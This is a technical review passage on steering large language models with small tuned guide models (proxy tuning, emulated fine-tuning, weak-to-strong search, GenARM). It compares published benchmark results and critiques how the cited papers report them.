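This is the clearest case of capping in the paper. Guidance improved both large models on both tests, by as much as 32 points, but in three of the four cases the guided model did worse than the 7B guide alone. The smaller differences are uncertain because the tests have so few problems. The guided 70B model beat the guide by 1.8 points on CodexEval, which is about three problems, and trailed it by 3.0 points on DS-1000, which is six. The guided 13B model trailed by 10.8 points on DS-1000, which is harder to attribute to chance. Running the code guide alone would usually have given better results with a fraction of the compute.

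In the regrouped formula, the large model can improve on the code guide only through the difference between the two untuned models. Liu, Han and colleagues hypothesise that this difference doesn't help because general pretraining at a larger scale is no longer useful once a model has specialised in a domain.

Rozière and colleagues' results give a rough test of whether larger models are still better after specialising in code. On the same 164 problems, the untuned Llama 2 models scored 25.2 at 7B, 34.8 at 13B and 59.4 at 70B, while the Python models scored 70.3, 77.4 and 89.3. The larger Python models were still clearly better than the 7B one, by 7 points at 13B and 19 at 70B, though the 70B model had also trained on about twice as much code. General pretraining also still helped. A 7B model trained on the code data from scratch ended at the level that Code Llama 7B had reached about halfway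 through training.

The hypothesis is too strong if it means that scale and general pretraining stop mattering for code. These results don't fully separate the two, because a larger model may also learn more from the same code. A narrower explanation fits better. The 13B model has a real advantage, but the difference between two general models' predictions describes it poorly. Where the untuned 13B and 7B models' predictions for the next token of a program differ, the guide has often already learned the answer from its extra training, and adding the difference then disturbs a good prediction.

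This would also explain why the 70B model did better than the 13B. Without guidance, the 70B model scored 62.0 on CodexEval, close to the guide's 68.9, while the 13B model scored less than half as much as the guide. Adding the 70B model's preferences would therefore have helped more often. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports a more extreme case, in which a guided model does worse than either the model or its guide alone when their pretrained knowledge differs greatly.

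Sampling may have made the problem worse by letting even small disturbances introduce errors. The chat tests did not use sampling, and the experiment didn't measure its effect separately.

### Guides trained for a single task

For the third set of guides, Liu, Han and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on one benchmark at a time, using either about 88,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, or about 7,500 problems from GSM. They also tuned the 13B and 70B models on the same data, which makes this their best-controlled comparison with direct tuning.

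| Test | Large model | Alone | Guide alone | Guided | Directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 13B | 36.8 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.9 | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 45.2 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 94% |
| GSM | 13B | 6.6 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 50.8 | 80% |
| GSM | 70B | 9.6 | 40.6 | 54.4 | 67.9 | 77% |

At 13B, the guide capped the results on both TriviaQA and GSM. On TriviaQA, the guided model scored the same as the guide, even though it closed 81% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 13B models. At 70B, the large model clearly contributed, recovering 7.3 of the 8.4 points between the guide and direct tuning on TriviaQA, but only 13.8 of 27.3 on GSM.

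Much of that difference probably comes from the kinds of answer the two tests require. A TriviaQA answer is a name or a short phrase, which the larger model is more likely to have learned. The guide mainly has to supply the right form, since only an exact match with a listed answer counts as correct. A GSM solution takes many steps, so the guide influences the reasoning repeatedly and can introduce an error each time.

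The 94% on TriviaQA also overstates how well guidance worked, because direct tuning did poorly there. The paper's appendix also tests LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA scored 66.0 at 13B and 75.3 at 70B, whereas training all the weights gave 59.5 and 63.1. *GPT-Fathom* found that the untuned models scored 70.0 and 74.0 when given a single example, although its rules for accepting an answer may have differed. Full tuning seems to have erased some of the larger models' knowledge, and guidance came close to a score that a better tuning method would have exceeded.

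On GSM, a guide trained for the task scored 17.6 points higher than the chat guide. Using it instead of the chat guide raised the guided 70B model's score by 22.4 points, to 54.4%, still slightly below the untuned 70B model's score with eight worked examples in its prompt. LoRA scored higher than guidance at 70B, with 63.0%, but lower at 13B, with 32.4%.

Shorter training time is the best argument for guidance here. Tuning the 7B guide on GSM took about two and a half hours, while training the 70B model with LoRA on the same hardware took 39 hours. For TriviaQA, the 7B guide took 30 hours and the 70B model took 459. But guidance runs three models for every answer, so heavy use would eventually cancel the saving.

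### Which tokens the guide changed

Liu, Han and colleagues measured how much the chat guide raised the probability of each token that the guided model chose. In GSM solutions, they compared the two sides of every equation. In "16 − 3 = 13", for example, the left side sets up the step and the right side gives its result. On average, guidance raised the probability of tokens on the left by 0.131 and of those on the right by 0.056. They conclude that guidance contributes more to formulating the reasoning than to producing the facts.

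The conclusion is plausible, but the measurement would favour it even if it were false. A competent large model may already give the only correct continuation of "16 − 3 =" a probability of 0.95, which guidance can raise by at most 0.05. An equation can reasonably begin in many ways, so a preference for one style of working could also produce a large shift on the left-hand side.

On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most included "Here", "Additionally", "While" and "common", in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "There is no scientific". These words help organise an answer or question a premise. However, the list includes only words that appeared at least 100 times in the answers, which excludes most names, dates and other specific facts.

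Guidance changed the large model's most probable token at 13.5% of positions on GSM and 24.6% on ToxiGen, with the other tests in between. The changes were most common near the start of an answer. But guiding only the first few tokens had limited success, because the large model tended to go back to repeating itself endlessly once guidance stopped.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found a similar pattern in directly tuned models. They agree with their untuned versions on the top token at most positions, and differ mostly on early tokens and on stylistic ones, such as transitions and safety disclaimers.

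Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of Llama 2 chat's improvement over the untuned model could be reproduced by changing style alone. They froze the untuned model except for its last layer, which turns its internal state into logits, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. The new layer could change which words the model was likely to produce but not how it processed the text. This recovered all of the chat model's improvement in toxicity and safety, 78% of its improvement on TruthfulQA and 58% on GSM. In one example, the model with the new layer set out every step of a shopping problem correctly, but added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694.

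They also extracted a simple restyling rule from the 7B models, which uses only the highest logits at each step. Applying it to Llama 2 13B raised the GSM score from 6.6% to 16.8%. From the same starting score, full guidance had reached 26.4% and direct tuning 32.4%. If the two groups' tests are as similar as their baselines suggest, restyling accounts for roughly half of the chat guide's gain, and the rest came from something that depends more closely on the problem. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) finds the same distinction with an even simpler method, which adds one fixed set of adjustments to the logits at every step. This can promote formatting but cannot supply correct reasoning.

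These results explain why toxicity transferred so much better than arithmetic, but they come from one kind of tuning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that the abilities of models trained specifically to reason may be less superficial. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that when models were trained for mathematics, imitating example solutions changed much of their presentation, while reinforcement learning changed fewer tokens, which were more closely related to the reasoning.

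### Varying the guidance weight on TruthfulQA

In a separate test on the open version of TruthfulQA, Liu, Han and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0. The share of true answers rose across the whole range, while the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4 and then fell.

They suggest that a little influence from the chat model helps the large model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer. TruthfulQA counts a refusal as true but not informative, so more refusals can raise truthfulness while lowering informativeness. A higher α imitates a more strongly tuned chat model, which for Llama 2 meant a more cautious one.

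The default α of 1 is therefore a compromise. In the main experiment, guiding the 70B model raised its share of true answers from 60.0% to 92.3% and lowered its share of informative answers from 93.6% to 92.8%. Most users would accept that trade-off, but someone who mainly wanted a substantive answer might prefer an α of 0.4.

Reasoning scores can respond differently to α. *ProxyThinker* (2025) used a 7B guide to steer a larger model on mathematics problems with images. Every α between 0.1 and 1.0 noticeably improved scores, but as α approached 1.5, capping appeared and the scores converged towards those of the guide alone. On TruthfulQA, the share of true answers continued to improve because more cautious answers score better, whether or not the large model contributes any knowledge. The Llama 2 sweep doesn't include code or arithmetic, so a different α might have reduced the capping in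 those experiments.

### Updating GPT-3.5 with a much weaker guide

The last experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a large model that outsiders could not train in the same way. Its training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and Liu, Han and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the news from June 2022 to December 2023. The tuned guide was Llama 2 7B after further training on ten web articles retrieved for each question, and the untuned guide was Llama 2 7B without that training. Because of the interface's five-token limit, the guidance adjusted only the four answer letters.

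| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untuned guide | 28.4% |
| Guide | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5, guided | 56.5% |

The guide scored 17 points lower than GPT-3.5 but raised GPT-3.5's score by 2.3 points, or about 80 questions. The subtraction left mainly what the small model had learned from the articles. A guide much weaker overall can therefore still help if its tuning added something the large model lacks.

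The conditions were favourable, though. The guide had trained on articles chosen to match the test questions, which a developer could not do for future questions. Each answer was also a single token, so errors could not accumulate. Even then, the articles improved the guide by 8.8 points and GPT-3.5 by only about a quarter as much.

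## Varying the scale of pretraining and of tuning separately

Liu, Han and colleagues used a 7B guide throughout their Llama 2 experiments and changed only the size of the large model. A few months earlier, Mitchell and colleagues had varied the size of both models to find out which qualities of a chat model come from large-scale pretraining and which from large-scale tuning. They called their method emulated fine-tuning because it imitates a model that nobody has trained, with pretraining at one size and tuning at another.

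### Up-scaling and down-scaling

The guidance formula adds a tuning shift to a pretrained model's logits, and the two parts can come from models of different sizes:

> up-scaled logits = large pretrained model's logits + small pair's tuning shift
>
> down-scaled logits = small pretrained model's logits + large pair's tuning shift

Up-scaling is ordinary guidance with α at 1. Down-scaling reverses the roles, so that a large tuned model steers a small pretrained one. It has little practical use, because anyone who can do it already has the large tuned model, which is cheaper to run by itself. Its value is that it completes a two-by-two comparison:

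| | Small tuning shift | Large tuning shift |
|---|---|---|
| Small pretrained model | Small tuned model | Down-scaled model |
| Large pretrained model | Up-scaled model | Large tuned model |

Here, tuning at a larger scale means tuning a larger model, not tuning on more examples. A 70B model may learn more than a 7B model from the same examples.

Mitchell and colleagues used three families of models: Llama 1, Falcon and Llama 2. Vicuna is Llama 1 tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The Falcon chat models also learned from shared conversations, whereas Llama 2 chat had reinforcement learning as well.

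| Family | Small pretrained and tuned models | Large pretrained model | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7B | 65B | Vicuna 33B |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 70B | 70B chat |
| Falcon | 7B | 180B | 180B chat |

In each family, all four systems answered 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Anthropic-HH contains everyday chatbot requests, such as for film recommendations or help with home maintenance. ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and its questions about science, history and politics require more factual knowledge.

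GPT-4 judged the answers. For factuality, it counted the errors in each one. For helpfulness, it estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. Mitchell and colleagues then rescaled both measures so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1:

> rescaled score = (combined model − small tuned model) ÷ (large tuned model − small tuned model)

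This score starts from the guide, whereas gap closed starts from the large model alone. For an up-scaled model, the score therefore directly measures capping. A score near 0 means the large model added almost nothing, even if the result is much better than the large model's unguided answers. The main experiment never scored the large pretrained models alone, so it can't detect degradation.

### What each kind of scale contributed

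| Family and prompts | Up-scaled, factuality | Up-scaled, helpfulness | Down-scaled, factuality | Down-scaled, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, Anthropic-HH | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Llama 1, ELI5 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2, Anthropic-HH | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.04 |
| Llama 2, ELI5 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Falcon, Anthropic-HH | 0.67 | 0.25 | −2.39 | 0.58 |
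| Falcon, ELI5 | 0.64 | 0.39 | −1.53 | 0.58 |
| Published average | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Up-scaling recovered most of the difference in factuality between the small and large tuned models, but less than a third of the difference in helpfulness. The paper reports the factuality gain as "nearly 70%", although the average in its chart is 0.73. Down-scaling, in which a large guide steers a small pretrained model, recovered about two thirds of the difference in helpfulness but much less of the difference in factuality.

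In all six rows, across the families, up-scaling did better than down-scaling on factuality and worse on helpfulness. The factuality gap was smallest for Llama 1 on ELI5, where up-scaling scored 0.83 and down-scaling scored 0.79.

However, the published average of 0.31 for down-scaled factuality can be reproduced only by counting both Falcon scores as zero. Both are far below zero, meaning that the combined model made many more errors than the small tuned model it was supposed to improve on. With their actual values, the average is −0.35, while the two Llama families alone average 0.46.

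The Falcon result has a few possible explanations. Mitchell and colleagues had to run the 180B models at reduced numerical precision for down-scaling, which they expected to affect quality somewhat. Rescaling also exaggerates a drop if the small and large tuned models make similar numbers of errors. Or the large guide may have learned to give detailed answers, and the small model got the details wrong. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a more capable guide isn't always safer.

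There was no tuned 65B model for Llama 1, so the up-scaled system, which used a 65B pretrained model, was compared with Vicuna 33B. A Llama 1 score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that guidance matched direct tuning of the 65B model, and the up-scaled scores are probably somewhat inflated.

### Which qualities a small guide caps

In these results, a small guide caps helpfulness much more than factuality. The most extreme case is Llama 1 on ELI5, where replacing the 7B pretrained model with a 65B one recovered 83% of the factuality difference but only 9% of the helpfulness difference.

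A plausible explanation is that factual accuracy depends on relatively few tokens. Once the guide has steered the response toward giving a number or a name, the large model can supply the right one if it has learned it. Helpfulness depends on many more choices, such as how to interpret the request, which points to include and when to stop. The guided model's predictions are close to the guide's at most tokens, so most of those choices come from the guide.

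The difference between factuality and helpfulness is less clear on other tests. Liu, Han and colleagues' scores can be put on the same scale, with the 7B guide at 0 and the directly tuned 70B model at 1. Every row except TriviaQA uses the Llama 2 chat guide that Mitchell and colleagues used.

| Test | Guide alone | Guided 70B | Directly tuned 70B | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, task guide | 54.7 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 0.87 |
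| AlpacaFarm | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.70 |
| GSM | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 0.27 |

TriviaQA fits the pattern, since it tests recall of facts and the large model contributed a lot. But AlpacaFarm, which measures something close to helpfulness, has a high score, and TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, has the lowest. The AlpacaFarm result is weak evidence because the guide was already within eight points of the directly tuned model. The TruthfulQA result is harder to dismiss. That test requires a model to resist familiar falsehoods as well as know the facts, and tuning may have a large effect on whether it resists them.

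"Factuality" therefore covers at least two abilities. A small guide doesn't seem to limit the large model's recall of names and figures, but it can limit how well the model judges a misleading question. It also limits multi-step arithmetic, which Mitchell and colleagues didn't test.

### Strengthening the large model's contribution

Starting from the regrouped formula, Mitchell and colleagues tried multiplying the difference between the two pretrained models by a number, which we can call the contrast weight:

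> guided logits = guide's logits + contrast weight × (large model's logits − untuned guide's logits)

Raising the contrast weight strengthens the effect of large-scale pretraining, whereas raising α strengthens the effect of tuning. With its weight set to 1, each formula gives ordinary guidance.

They tested contrast weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 on HumanEval with Llama 2, counting one attempt per problem instead of the ten that Liu, Han and colleagues allowed. This time they also scored the large model alone.

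| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 7B chat guide | 12.8% |
| 70B alone | 20.7% |
| Guided 70B, contrast weight 1 | 22.0% |
| Guided 70B, contrast weight 1.2 | 24.4% |
| Guided 70B, contrast weight 1.5 | 25.6% |
| 70B chat | 28.0% |

The paper reports that guidance closed 84% of the gap, but it uses the guide's score as the baseline. Measured from the large model's score without a guide, the best setting closed 67% of the gap. Ordinary guidance closed only 18%, which is about two more problems solved on a test of 164.

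The guide scored eight points lower than the large model, but the guided model did slightly better than the large model alone. The weak guide did no visible harm here, though at the ordinary setting the gain was hardly enough to justify running it. The higher weights look more useful, but Mitchell and colleagues compared them on the same problems they used to report the result, so the best weight's score may be partly luck.

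On ELI5, a higher contrast weight reduced both factual errors and helpfulness, though helpfulness stayed above the guide's. This also supports the main finding, since giving more influence to large-scale pretraining improved factual accuracy but somewhat weakened the qualities that came from tuning.

The filter described earlier, which ignores the contrast for tokens that the guide considers unlikely, made little difference. These are the full results with a contrast weight of 1:

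| Share of the guide's probability kept | Factual errors per answer | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 95% | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 90% | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 80% | 0.348 | 67.0 |

The best setting avoided about one error in every 90 answers, while the stricter settings added about one in every 20. There is no steady trend, so the small improvement at 95% could easily be chance.

### Mixing a helpful guide with a harmless one

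Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict. If someone asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars, the most helpful answer is a practical plan and the least harmful is a refusal. Tuning normally fixes the balance between the two, but guidance makes it adjustable because tuning shifts from different guides can be added.

Mitchell and colleagues tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. One copy learned from the part of Anthropic-HH that rewards helpfulness and the other from the part that rewards harmlessness. They then mixed the two shifts:

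> combined shift = λ × helpful guide's shift + (1 − λ) × harmless guide's shift

With λ at 1, only the helpful guide has any influence, and with λ at 0, only the harmless one does.

In an invented example, the large model is equally likely to begin its reply with "First", leading to a plan, or "Sorry", leading to a refusal. For the guitar thief, the helpful guide's shift favours "First" by 2 points and the harmless guide's shift favours "Sorry" by 4. The mixed shift favours "Sorry" by 4 − 6λ, so "First" becomes the more likely opening once λ exceeds two thirds. If the question is how to tune a guitar, the harmless guide's shift may favour neither word, and "First" is then more likely at any λ above 0. A good harmless guide therefore makes the model refuse dangerous requests without making it refuse everything else.

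The experiment varied λ and had GPT-4 judge how helpful the answers were and how many were harmful. The results formed a smooth frontier, showing the helpfulness available at each rate of harmful answers. With the same guides, the 70B model was more helpful than the 7B model at every rate of harmful answers.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to transfer alignment to a larger model without losing the benefit of its size. It is consistent with the limits on helpfulness found in the main experiment, because a small guide can prevent most of the possible gain in helpfulness and still allow some.

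Other results suggest that refusing harmful requests requires little from the large model. Chen and colleagues applied their restyling rule, a simplified version of the 7B chat model's shift, to Llama 2 13B. The rule cut the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 80% to zero. It also cut harmful answers from 96% to 8% in a 7B chat model that had lost its safety training through further tuning, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 46.6% to 45.6%.

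An adjustable balance has an obvious drawback, though. Whoever controls λ can turn harmlessness off as easily as on.

### How reliable the scores are

Most of the evidence for the difference between factuality and helpfulness comes from GPT-4's judgements. To check them, Mitchell and colleagues asked paid human raters whether each of 100 ELI5 answers contained any factual error. The raters agreed with GPT-4 on 61%. Because the answers came from a model whose answers GPT-4 judged to be wrong about half the time, random labels would have agreed with GPT-4 on about 50%.

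The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, and if GPT-4 and the human raters were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4 was right about 91% of the time and the human raters about 70%. These are upper limits, since they could have agreed on a wrong answer. GPT-4 was probably the better judge, but the researchers supplied the deciding labels themselves. They also checked only whether an answer contained an error, while the main experiment used the number of errors.

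They ran no such check for helpfulness, relying on earlier work that found GPT-4's preferences reasonable. The error count also doesn't adjust for length, so a short or vague answer can score well on factuality by making fewer claims. If a large pretrained model tends to shorten the guide's answers, up-scaling would look more factual and less helpful even without improving the model's knowledge. The HumanEval and TriviaQA results make it unlikely that this explains everything, because a vague answer fails both tests.

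Another limitation is that each family has only one small guide, always 7B, and one set of much larger models. This is enough to compare the two kinds of scale, but not to show how large a guide has to be before it stops limiting helpfulness. The experiment also doesn't test mathematics or other long reasoning.

### Later work

Later work has mostly repeated only up-scaling, probably because developers have no use for down-scaling. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also combines models of different sizes, but it trains a small model's shift into a larger model's weights.

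The closest later experiment is in *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), which used emulated fine-tuning as a baseline on Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3. The three newer families had guides of two sizes, the smallest with half a billion parameters and the largest with three billion. All the guides learned from the same example answers. The main tests were GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, so they don't separate factuality from helpfulness.

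Their own method trains one small model to produce the shift directly, so it doesn't need an untuned guide. It was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning and faster. Llama 2 13B took 26 milliseconds per token on its own, 28 with the new method and 40 with emulated fine-tuning.

In some experiments, they trained the small model to make its shift more even across tokens. This generally made the small model less accurate by itself, but it didn't lower the guided model's accuracy and sometimes raised it. The small model's own accuracy is therefore an imperfect predictor of how well it steers.

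Chijiwa and colleagues also found a clear case of degradation on HumanEval, where their method lowered the scores of Falcon 3 7B and 10B below what those models achieved alone. Training had barely improved the coding of the 1-billion-parameter small model, and they conclude that its shift acted as noise when applied to the larger models. The Llama 2 chat guide was also poor at coding but caused no such degradation. Whether tuning taught the guide anything useful about the task seems to matter more than how good the guide is at it.

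The OLMo 2 experiment by Hayase and colleagues fits the original finding better, since the 1B guide capped Llama 3.1 8B on judged answer quality but not on general knowledge. The guide didn't cap the larger model on GSM8K either, so a small guide doesn't always limit arithmetic performance.

The up-scaling results have therefore partly held up. Newer large models still contribute knowledge that a small guide lacks, and judged answer quality can still be no better than the guide's. The claim that helpfulness follows the scale of tuning has less support because it depends on the down-scaling results from 2023.

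## Small preference models that guide stronger chat models

Most of the large models in the experiments so far had not been tuned, so even a weak guide could raise their scores just by getting them to answer the question. Modern chat models already do that. A small guide may still have learned preferences that a chat model lacks, but it also writes less well, so following it too closely could make the chat model's output worse.

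One way to reduce that risk is to have the large model write complete drafts and use the small pair only to choose between them. Another is to keep adjusting every token's probability but train the guide specifically to do this.

### Choosing among the large model's drafts

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, leave the large model's probabilities unchanged. Their method keeps a few partial answers at a time and repeatedly extends them with short chunks of text. For 70B models, they kept two partial answers, sampled two chunks to follow each and made every chunk 30 tokens long. The search then runs as follows:

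1. The large model samples two chunks for each partial answer, which gives four candidates.
2. The guide and the untuned guide read each candidate, and the program adds up the tuning shift over all the tokens written so far.
3. The program keeps the two candidates with the highest totals and discards the other two.
4. These steps repeat until both remaining answers are complete. The program then returns the one with the higher total.

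Suppose the tuned guide gives one candidate a log-probability of −40 and the untuned guide gives it −43, while a second candidate gets −35 and −34. The program subtracts the untuned guide's log-probability from the tuned guide's, so the first candidate scores +3 and the second −1. It ranks the first higher, even though the tuned guide on its own would be about 150 times as likely to produce the second.

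If a chunk is as long as a whole answer and the search keeps only one, the method becomes best-of-N sampling, in which the large model writes N complete answers and the program returns the one with the highest score.

Scoring chunks also reduces the error from adjusting one token at a time. In the earlier two-token example, token-by-token guidance was right 74% of the time, because it couldn't favour opening A, which suited the large model better. If the large model instead drafts four complete answers and the program picks the one with the highest shift, the result is right 94% of the time, and 85% of answers open with A.

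The main protection against a weak guide is that every candidate is something the large model might have written anyway. Picking one chunk out of four can make a chunk at most four times as likely as it was, whereas a tuning shift can multiply a token's odds by any amount.

This table shows the chance of ending up with a right chunk in two extreme cases.

| Candidates | Large model right 90% of the time, guide always prefers a wrong chunk | Large model right 30% of the time, guide always prefers a right chunk |
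|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 51% |
| 4 | 66% | 76% |
| 16 | 19% | 99.7% |

The harmful shift in the earlier example cut the same 90% to 32% at α = 1. Choosing among a few candidates does less damage than that shift, but choosing among 16 with a badly mistaken guide does more.

Random errors do less harm. If the guide's scores are unrelated to which chunk is right, the chance of a right choice stays at 90% however many candidates there are. Random changes to token probabilities do lower it. A shift of 2.2 points that is equally likely to favour the right or wrong token lowers the average to 74%. This may matter in practice, since Chijiwa and colleagues concluded that their small model's shift acted as noise when it degraded Falcon 3 on code.

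The same restriction limits the benefit, because the guide cannot supply an answer that the large model never proposes. Search therefore suits a chat model that sometimes writes a very good answer better than a pretrained model that rarely does. (Other methods limit the guide differently, by having it draft only the opening of an answer or by using a value model to steer at a few tokens.)

Another practical advantage of search is that it needs only text from the large model, which the small models can split into their own tokens. It therefore works when the models have different vocabularies, and with closed models whose probabilities aren't available, provided that the interface lets the model continue a partial answer.

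### Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on five chat models with two ready-made 7B guides, Zephyr and the preference-tuned version of Tulu 2. They paired each guide with its version from just before preference tuning, which had already trained on example answers, so the shift contained only the effect of that last stage.

For each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo judged the model's answer against one it had written itself. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the test also gives a length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model to estimate how often the judge would have preferred an answer if both had been equally long (*RainbowPO*, 2024). This correction raises the test's correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

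These are the length-controlled win rates, in percent. Alone, the Zephyr guide won 13.2% and the Tulu guide 9.5%.

| Large model | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
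| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

Search improved every model with both guides, by 2.9 to 4.7 points. Chance could explain part of any single gain, but it probably doesn't explain gains in all ten comparisons. The results show no sign of capping. Llama 3 70B improved most with the weaker guide, Tulu, which won only about a quarter as often as the model it steered.

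Best-of-N did worse than search in all ten comparisons, although both used the same number of samples (16 for the two smaller Llama models and four for the others). With the Tulu guide, best-of-N slightly lowered Llama 3 8B's score. Discarding weak drafts early seems to help. Search's advantage was smallest for GPT-3.5, where it used chunks of 100 tokens because the interface had to reprocess the whole text for every new chunk.

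The gains also seem to come from the guides, not just from the search. When Zhou and colleagues searched without a guide for the text that was most probable under the large model, the four Llama models' scores changed by at most one point, with two rising and two falling.

They also tried the ordinary guidance formula on the two Llama 2 models, which share the guides' vocabulary. They tested four values of α between 0.67 and 4 and reported the best result. With the Zephyr guide, the best α was 4, and the win rates fell from 10.1% to 9.1% and from 16.2% to 15.5%. With the Tulu guide, the best α was 1, and the scores hardly changed. The small pairs that helped when choosing drafts did not help, and sometimes did slight harm, when they changed every token's probability.

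This only weakly supports the case for search, because drops of a point or less could be chance, and an α below 0.67 might have avoided them. Zhou and colleagues also had two reward models grade the answers. Both graded ordinary guidance higher for Llama 2 70B with the Tulu guide, although the paper reports that search did best on every measure.

The experiment did not include directly tuned large models for comparison, because the guides' exact training was too hard to reproduce on the large models. We therefore can't calculate how much of the improvement from direct tuning the guides achieved.

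### What happens as the search widens

A wider search gives the guide more influence, much as a higher α does. If the guide's scores follow a bell curve, the best of four candidates scores on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 16 about 1.8. Each fourfold increase in the number of candidates raises the best score by less than the last. The answers improve only to the extent that the guide's score reflects their real quality, and Zhou and colleagues warn that strong steering can over-optimise the score.

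They varied the search settings on two simpler tasks, writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. The guide was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the large models had between 774 million and 8 billion. With 16 candidates at each step, reviews were best when the search kept one partial answer and sampled 16 chunks to continue it. Summaries were best with eight partial answers and two chunks for each, probably because an early choice that looks good can lead to a poor summary. Short chunks worked well for reviews, but summaries needed chunks of intermediate length.

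On film reviews, ordinary guidance with α at 4 beat search, perhaps because changing single words such as "hate" to "love" is enough for that task. On summaries, search did much better than ordinary guidance and came close to direct tuning, even though most of the large models already summarised better than the guide.

The AlpacaEval runs used a single setting for each large model, so they don't show how much a wider search would help or harm a strong chat model.

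### A guide trained to score tokens

Search makes the large model write several chunks for each one it keeps. GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, has it write only one answer and goes back to adjusting each token:

> guided probability ∝ large model's probability × (guide's probability)^α

The guide learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Training minimises

> −log σ(b × (guide's log-probability of the preferred answer − guide's log-probability of the rejected answer))

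where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and b is a constant. Direct preference optimization has almost the same objective, but it measures both log-probabilities relative to the model before tuning. GenARM drops that comparison, so the program runs two models at each step instead of three.

Xu and colleagues prove that a guide of this form can represent any reward for whole answers. They raise *e* to the power of each answer's reward and divide by the sum of these values over all answers. This gives probabilities whose logs differ from the rewards only by a constant for each question, which doesn't affect the ranking of answers.

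But without the untuned guide, GenARM's formula keeps any mistake that the small model made both before and after tuning, which the subtraction would cancel. With α at 1 and only one competing token, a guide that gives the right token a probability of 0.05 cuts the large model's probability for that token from 0.9 to 0.32, even if tuning didn't change the guide at all. Preference training might correct such an error, since the guide only has to rank answers, but the guide starts as an ordinary language model and may keep many of its mistakes.

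Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, prove that as α grows without limit, this formula always ends up choosing the guide's most probable token, so the guide's ability caps the result. The proof also applies to their own method, because their program combines the two models with the same formula, though they present the cap as a flaw in earlier methods that their training avoids. The proof has little bearing on moderate weights, such as the α of 1 that Xu and colleagues used in their first test.

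In that test, a 7B guide steered a 7B model on everyday requests. GenARM roughly tied with a directly tuned model, with GPT-4 preferring GenARM's answers 48% of the time and the tuned model's 45% of the time. GenARM beat an older method, ARGS, by 65% to 26%. ARGS also adjusts one token at a time, but its reward model was trained only on complete answers and scores unfinished ones unreliably. On longer answers, ARGS produced gibberish at its usual weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues reduced the weight to 0.4.

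### How much of direct tuning the guide recovers

The main experiment used a 7B guide trained on preference data to steer Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all already tuned on example answers. The baselines were Tulu 2 models of the same sizes trained with direct preference optimization on data from the same collection.

Xu and colleagues ran AlpacaEval 2 twice, once with answers from the plain Tulu 2 7B as the reference and once with GPT-4's. They describe the gap closed only approximately:

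| Large model | Reference: Tulu 2 7B | Reference: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | over 100% | about 100% |
| 13B | nearly 100% | about 100% |
| 70B | over 70% | over 60% length-controlled, 50% raw |

The pattern resembles the Llama 2 results on arithmetic. A 7B guide can replace direct tuning for a model of similar size, but it recovers a smaller share of the benefit as the large model grows. The experiment didn't score text the guide wrote on its own, so it can't show directly whether the guide capped the 70B model.

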